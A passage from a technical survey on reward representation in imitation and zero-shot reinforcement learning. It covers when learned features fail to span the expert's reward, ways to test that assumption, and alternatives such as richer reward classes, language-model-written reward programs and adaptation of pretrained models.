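On the half-cheetah and the hopper, combining the prediction loss and the penalty gives much higher scores than using either alone. On the walker, features trained only to be uncorrelated score 95, even though their loss ignores how the robot moves. This is probably because all policies in this comparison had an extra term that kept them close to the recorded actions, many of which came from an expert. A policy can do well on such data by copying, so high scores are weak evidence that the features express the reward. The penalty also made the forward-backward loss perform worse on every robot, so uncorrelated features aren't better in general. With four seeds and standard deviations of up to 29, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

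### Where the data are thin

Both the prediction loss and the penalty are averages over recorded states, so they constrain φ little or not at all in states that are rare or missing in the data. Reward weights fitted to labelled states have the same problem. Suppose the reward is −|x|, the only feature is x, and the labelled states are 98% cells 1 to 3, in equal parts, and 1% each cells 4 and 5. On the left, −|x| equals x, so the regression returns a weight of 0.94 and explains 88% of the average squared reward. A zero-shot agent with this weight goes right and moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5, earning −13.26, the worst possible return. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) proposes that the agent collect the reward data itself by repeatedly choosing a policy, running it and updating its estimate of the task. In the corridor, the agent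 would soon discover that the right side is bad, but no weight on x could keep it near the middle.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) measured how much forward-backward methods depend on their data. The same method scored 389, 269 and 111 on three full datasets collected by agents that explored in different ways. With only 100,000 steps from each dataset, it averaged 99.

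The cause was again the overestimated value of actions missing from the data. The training target for one step depends on the action that currently looks best in the next state. If the data don't contain that action, nothing corrects an overestimate of its value. Penalising such actions raised the average from 99 to 148 on the small datasets, but only from 256 to 267 on the full ones.

On recordings of half-trained agents like those above, the uncorrected method scored 10% as high as a method trained on the single task, and the correction multiplied its score by 6.8. In Jajoo and colleagues' comparison, forward-backward features reached about half of an expert's score on similar data once the policies had to stay close to the recorded actions. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from the policies rather than from a poor span.

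### Rewards in the span that training rarely samples

Zero-shot training usually draws the weight vectors z uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that the agent learns very little from most of the resulting rewards.

Suppose the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector of length 10. Under a random reward whose weight vector has length 1, their returns typically differ by 10/√d, where d is the number of features. That is 1.4 for 50 features and 0.32 for 1,000. More generally, the variance of returns between policies, averaged over random rewards, is the total variance of their feature expectations divided by d. Bendib and colleagues assume that this total grows more slowly than d, because the laws of motion allow only a limited range of behaviour. The differences in return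 then approach zero as features are added. Scaling down a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so these shrinking differences matter only because training errors don't shrink with the reward.

Their remedy is to take the weights from the data. They cut 10,000 random stretches out of the recorded paths, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the result to length 1. Of all weight vectors of length 1, the resulting vector gives its stretch the highest discounted reward. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and draw z from it.

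With 50 features and five seeds, this method did better in 13 of 15 comparisons across several kinds of features, with an average gain of 20%. In one test, returns rose from 464 to 579 on the cheetah, from 560 to 611 on the walker and from 634 to 704 on the quadruped. Using whole paths instead of stretches did worse than uniform sampling on the walker and the quadruped. Bendib and colleagues explain that a whole path mixes several behaviours and, on the quadruped, consists mostly of failure.

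The difference between the two sampling methods was largest when there were many features. With 750 and 1,000 features, performance on the cheetah and the walker was close to failure under uniform sampling but stayed fairly stable under sampling from the data. Adding features can therefore bring a reward into the span but worsen the policy for that reward. Jajoo and colleagues drew some of their weight vectors from the features of recorded states, which may be one reason 512 features worked for them.

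Sampling from the data yields few training rewards from behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings. Bendib and colleagues also acknowledge that no sampling scheme can recover a reward outside the span. These limits matter most for imitation methods like that of Pirotta and colleagues, which can only choose among the policies π_z. Successor Feature Matching, by contrast, trains one policy for one expert and never samples rewards.

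### When the dynamics change

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, by Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, keeps a forward-backward model fixed and changes only how the learner chooses z from demonstrations. The standard choice is the z whose policy's actions have the smallest average squared difference from the expert's actions over the states the expert visited. If friction or gravity changes, the agent will reach other states, where this policy may differ much more from the expert.

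The simpler of their two methods guards against this by minimizing a worst-case average, in which a share ε of the weight moves from the states where the policy copies the expert best to the single state where it copies the expert worst. The second method is less pessimistic because it allows only shifts that the expert's policy could produce under some dynamics.

Agrawal and colleagues connect ε to the physics by proving that if the probabilities of the next state change by at most ε′ everywhere, the expert's distribution over states changes by at most γε′/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a 1% change in the dynamics already allows a 99% shift in that distribution, so the result gives little guidance on which ε to use. They tried five values of ε and chose 0.8. Smaller values gave higher returns in the original world, but those returns fell sharply when the ground became softer or stiffer.

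The experiments used the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped, with four demonstrations per task, and changed quantities such as gravity, body mass, friction and motor strength. As the changes grew, the standard method lost the most in the majority of settings, and the second robust method lost the least. The three methods took 1, 5 and 10 minutes per task, while robust methods that train from scratch took more than five hours. With 100,000 steps of pretraining data, no method was clearly better, and a consistent difference appeared only at a million steps.

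These experiments hardly test the span assumption, because a pretrained model of the same kind produced the demonstrations, so the expert showed the kind of behaviour such models can produce. Demonstrations from an independent expert could depend on something the features leave out, and changing z would not supply it.

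## How to test the assumption and how to work without it

In a benchmark, the simulator supplies the true reward, so it is possible to check whether the features omit part of it. Outside benchmarks, the only evidence is how people behave, and a learner can at best detect that its features don't explain this behaviour. Some methods address such omissions by changing the features, replacing weighted sums of features with a different class of rewards, or correcting the policy after the first attempt.

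### Regressing the true reward on the features

The basic test is a linear regression of the reward on φ(s), with an intercept because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is better. The result depends heavily on which states are included.

The fit must be measured on different states from those used to estimate the weights. With 128 features, a regression on 128 states can fit any reward exactly, and on 200 states it explains about 64% of a reward made of random numbers. Successive states of a running robot are nearly identical, so holding out whole episodes is safer than holding out single states.

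The test must also cover the states that the learner's own policy visits. In the corridor with the reward x/2 and the single feature |x|, the fit was perfect on the expert's path but wrong for a learner that went left. If the true reward is known, one can also calculate how much return the learner loses because of the remainder, by comparing the remainder's discounted totals along the two paths. Here they are 0 for the expert and −13.26 for the learner, which accounts for the whole gap in return. The comparison also ignores harmless errors, such as the remainder when x² is used to approximate −|x|.

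If the fit is poor, training a nonlinear network on the same features can help find the reason. If the network succeeds, as it would for the reward −|x| and the feature x, the features contain the necessary information, but the reward is not a linear function of them. If the network also fails, as it would for the inverse dynamics features that gave cells 1 and 4 the same values, the features lack that information. The length of the weight vector is also worth reporting.

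The return can't replace these measurements, because it can be high when the features miss part of the reward, or low when the features capture all of it but the policy trained badly.

### Noticing that no reward fits

When nobody can write down the reward, a learner usually picks the weights that best explain the human's behaviour, even if they explain it badly. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have a robot arm check whether any weights explain the behaviour. The arm carries a cup along a planned path, which a person can correct by pushing the arm. The robot calculates how the push would change the rest of the path and which features would change as a result. The usual method then shifts the weights in favour of those changes.

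This fails when the person cares about something that isn't on the list. Suppose the only feature on the list is the cup's height above the table, and someone pushes the robot's arm away from their body. If the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot learns to stay close to the table.

Bobu and colleagues use the fact that such a push is an inefficient way to lower the arm. The robot calculates the smallest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push u. It then estimates

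β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. A high β means that the person pushed efficiently for the known features. As a simplified example in two dimensions, take a push of 4 units sideways and 3 downwards. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down, so β = 2/(2·(25 − 9)) = 0.06. Someone who wants the cup lower might push down by 3 and slip sideways by 0.5, which gives a β of 4. The usual method would treat both pushes alike, because they lower the arm equally.

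To decide what counts as a high β, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their corrections. They then recalculated β as if the robot knew different subsets of the features. On average, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature being corrected. Corrections of unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. The test compares averages, so it doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

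In a second study, 12 participants corrected the robot while it was learning. The new method makes smaller changes to the weights when β suggests that the known features don't explain the push. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought the features of its path significantly closer to those of the desired path than the usual method did. When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person was trying to teach it.

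### From corrections to demonstrations

The same group extended the idea to complete demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, assume that a person is more likely to demonstrate a path with a higher return. If Φ(path) is the total of the features along a path, its probability is proportional to

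exp(β · w·Φ(path))

(The paper uses costs, so its sign is reversed.) The robot keeps a joint belief about w and β. Doubling w and halving β would leave all probabilities the same, so the weight vector w must have length 1 for β to have a definite meaning. If some w makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, the belief concentrates on that w and a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all weights at low values of β, and the robot can stop and ask.

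In the corridor with the reward −|x| and the single feature x, w can only be 1 or −1. The coin-tossing expert goes left as often as right, so over many demonstrations the best β is zero for both weights. A weight of zero would fit this expert perfectly but reveal nothing about its reward. Fixing the length of w at 1 rules out that weight, so the fit gives β = 0 instead, which warns that the feature may not capture the reward.

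The warning doesn't always appear. If the reward is x/2 and the only feature is |x|, the expert reaches the highest possible total of |x|, so the robot wrongly infers with high confidence that |x| is the reward.

The results were similar when twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot used three features: speed of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

- When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights.
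- When they kept it away from their own body, which was not on the list, confidence was low for all weights.
- When they did this from a different starting position, some of the paths also avoided the laptop. From such a path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they kept the cup close to the table, single demonstrations were inconclusive even though the robot knew the feature. The best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights.

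A low β can mean that a feature is missing or that the person doesn't behave as the model expects. β can also be high despite a missing feature if a known feature correlates with it. More varied demonstrations help with both problems. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer class of rewards makes missing features harder to detect, because some reward in the class will explain almost any single input.

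This is a serious problem for learned features. Their robot had three features, while Successor Feature Matching has 128. With 128 features, some weighted sum will probably make most demonstrations look close to optimal, even if the expert's reward is outside the span. The check is most useful for short, handwritten lists of features, but a designer could also find a gap in those by thinking about the task.

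### Teaching the missing features

If someone knows which features are missing, they can add them, for example by installing an extra sensor on a car. Haug and colleagues tested a greedy teacher, which always adds the available feature that lowers the teaching risk most. They used 20-by-20 grids with 70 random features to choose from and averaged the results over 100 runs. The greedy teacher did clearly better than one that added features at random. A third teacher simulated the learner with each available feature in turn and picked the one that gave the best performance. It did slightly better than the greedy teacher, but it took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. On smaller grids with a few very good and very bad cells, the greedy teacher usually added the features for those cells first.

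Teaching risk ignores the environment's dynamics, so greedily adding the feature that lowers it most can waste a round. For a learner in the corridor that sees cells 3 and 5, adding cell 1 lowers the risk most but provides no new information. Adding cell 4 instead would let the learner work out the visits to all five cells, and matching would then guarantee the expert's return.

A teacher keeps the span assumption and tries to make it true. The teacher must know the reward weights and what the learner's features leave out, so teaching is another way of supplying privileged features. It can still be worthwhile if the reward is easy to calculate but the sensors are expensive, because the teacher then knows which sensor to buy first.

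### Features that depend on the task

A fixed list of d features can express only weighted sums of those features. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, let some features depend on reward information calculated from the others. They divide the backward features B of a forward-backward model into blocks. They first calculate z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)] as usual, then z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], where the features in the second block depend on z₁, and so on for up to eight blocks.

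In the corridor, let the first block have one feature for the left side (cells 1 and 2) and one for the right side (cells 4 and 5). The second block has a single feature, which distinguishes between the two cells on whichever side has the higher average reward. For a reward of 1 in cell 4, this gives

½·(0, 0, 0, 1, 1) + ½·(0, 0, 0, 1, −1) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

A reward in cell 1, 2 or 5 works the same way, so three numbers are enough for a reward in any one of these four cells. A fixed list would need four features. But if cells 2 and 4 both have rewards, the third number can separate the two cells on only one side, and the reward on the other side stays spread over two cells.

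The rewards that such a model can express form a curved surface instead of a flat span. The surface still has only d dimensions, so most rewards lie outside it. One must still assume that the expert's reward belongs to a particular class of functions, but this class is different and suits rewards that one can describe roughly first and then in more detail.

The clearest benefit was on a simulated arm that had to reach eight target positions, where using four blocks raised the score by about 15% over the same method with fixed features. For the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped, scores rose slightly on tasks that had not contributed to the training data. On nine standard datasets of robot movement, the total score rose from 696 to 720, which Cetin and colleagues consider within the margin of error. Changing how the policies learn from recorded actions had a much larger effect, more than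 doubling the arm's score at the best number of features. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards the model can express may not have been the main limitation in these tasks.

The method needs little extra computation, although the dependence on z makes training noisier. Imitation poses a further problem because the program needs the reward to calculate z₁, and without z₁ it can't determine which features to match. It could try to match the second block for every possible z₁, but the list of features would again be very long.

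### Neural networks and programs as rewards

One can also give up weighted sums altogether. Let F be any class of reward functions, such as all those that a certain neural network can compute. If the true reward is in F, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ the largest gap in return between expert and learner under any f in F

This is the guarantee for feature matching with F in place of the span. Unlike the witness, the function with the largest gap has no formula when F is a class of neural networks, so moment matching and similar methods need an adversary to search for it.

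In the corridor with the reward −|x|, a network that receives x can compute 1 − |x|. The coin-tossing expert and the learner in the outer cells differ by 8.53 under this function, the largest gap that any function with values between −1 and 1 can produce. The adversary would therefore distinguish the learner from the expert even though their totals of x match.

A richer class of functions is harder to search and needs more demonstrations, because a flexible network can also fit accidental details of a short recording. Moment matching, which uses the richer class, did worse on average than Successor Feature Matching in the ten-task experiment with one demonstration per task.

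A more restricted alternative is to write the reward as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this in Python. It gives the model states from expert demonstrations and from a randomly acting agent, and the model writes several functions that should score the expert's states higher. A search procedure keeps the functions that best separate the two groups and returns them to the model for revision, along with states they scored wrongly. In the robot tasks, an agent then trains on the best function, and the states it visits are added to the group that should score low. The method doesn't require the true reward or a description of the task.

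The table compares returns on four simulated robots. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, and AIRL is a later one designed to recover a reusable reward.

| Robot | True reward | Program by GPT-4o | Program by Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
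| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GAIL improves with more demonstrations on every robot, and on the humanoid it matches an agent trained on the true reward. The programs do well on the three simpler robots. On the humanoid with 200 demonstrations, they do worse than both adversarial methods, despite the paper's claim that they match or outperform the alternatives on all tasks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

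In a set of maze puzzles, eight expert demonstrations were enough to find programs that scored all the expert's states above the others. Agents trained on these programs usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and often much better than GAIL with 2,000 demonstrations. However, the comparison favours the programs because they received a table listing the type and colour of every object, while GAIL's reward network received images. Because the puzzles end on success, Sapora and colleagues also counted only the last state of each demonstration as a good example. This choice builds in the information that the reward is about reaching a goal.

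A program can also separate the expert's states from others without finding the expert's reward. In a puzzle about opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the program and 79% with the true reward. The program may have given the wrong reward in situations missing from the examples, or it may have been correct but given the agent too little guidance along the way. In another puzzle, agents got stuck until the language model revised its program to reward partial progress.

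Neural networks and programs both remove the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum, but the reward must still belong to some class of functions. For programs, this class contains the functions that a language model will generate and that depend on quantities it can read from the state. This class suits many rewards that people write. The capped velocity in the reward for running, for example, is one line of code, min(v, 2). A neural network may be better suited to a preference that the expert can't put into words, such as what makes a ride comfortable.

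### Correcting the first guess

A pretrained model can also start from an imperfect fit and improve by trial and error. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025), the program first fits the reward by regression, as usual, to get a weight vector z_r. It then acts in the environment, observes the true rewards and adjusts z, leaving the pretrained policy network unchanged. The search is fairly easy because z has a few hundred entries, whereas the policy network has millions of parameters.

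They propose two ways to do this. One of them, called ReLA, splits the action value into a part that the features express and a part that they don't:

value under r = z_r·ψ(s, a) + value under the remainder r − z_r·φ

The pretrained model supplies the first part. A small new network learns the second from experience, and the program moves z in the direction that raises the sum. The other method, LoLA, needs no new network. It draws several versions of z close to the current one, runs each for a few steps from the same state, and adds up the true rewards plus the pretrained model's estimate of later rewards. It then moves z towards the versions that did better than the rest. For a fair comparison, the program must return to the same state before each run, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a physical robot.

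Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks with four kinds of pretrained models, including forward-backward and Hilbert features. They report improvements of 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, though they chose the settings by performance on the same tasks. So the pretrained models already contained better policies than the regression had selected, and part of the loss blamed on poor features comes from choosing z badly.

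This can happen in the ring of 100 cells, where the regression returned zero for a reward in two opposite cells. The model still has a policy for reaching each cell, so a search over z would soon find one that leads to a reward. But a search would not help in the corridor if the agent can stay in place, its only feature is the slowest eigenfunction, and it receives a reward only in cell 4. Its pretrained policies head for one end or the other, and none stops in cell 4.

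Adaptation can therefore work when the reward lies outside the span, but only if one of the pretrained policies is good for that reward. It also needs the true reward while the agent is acting. An imitator doesn't have this reward, so someone would have to score its attempts.
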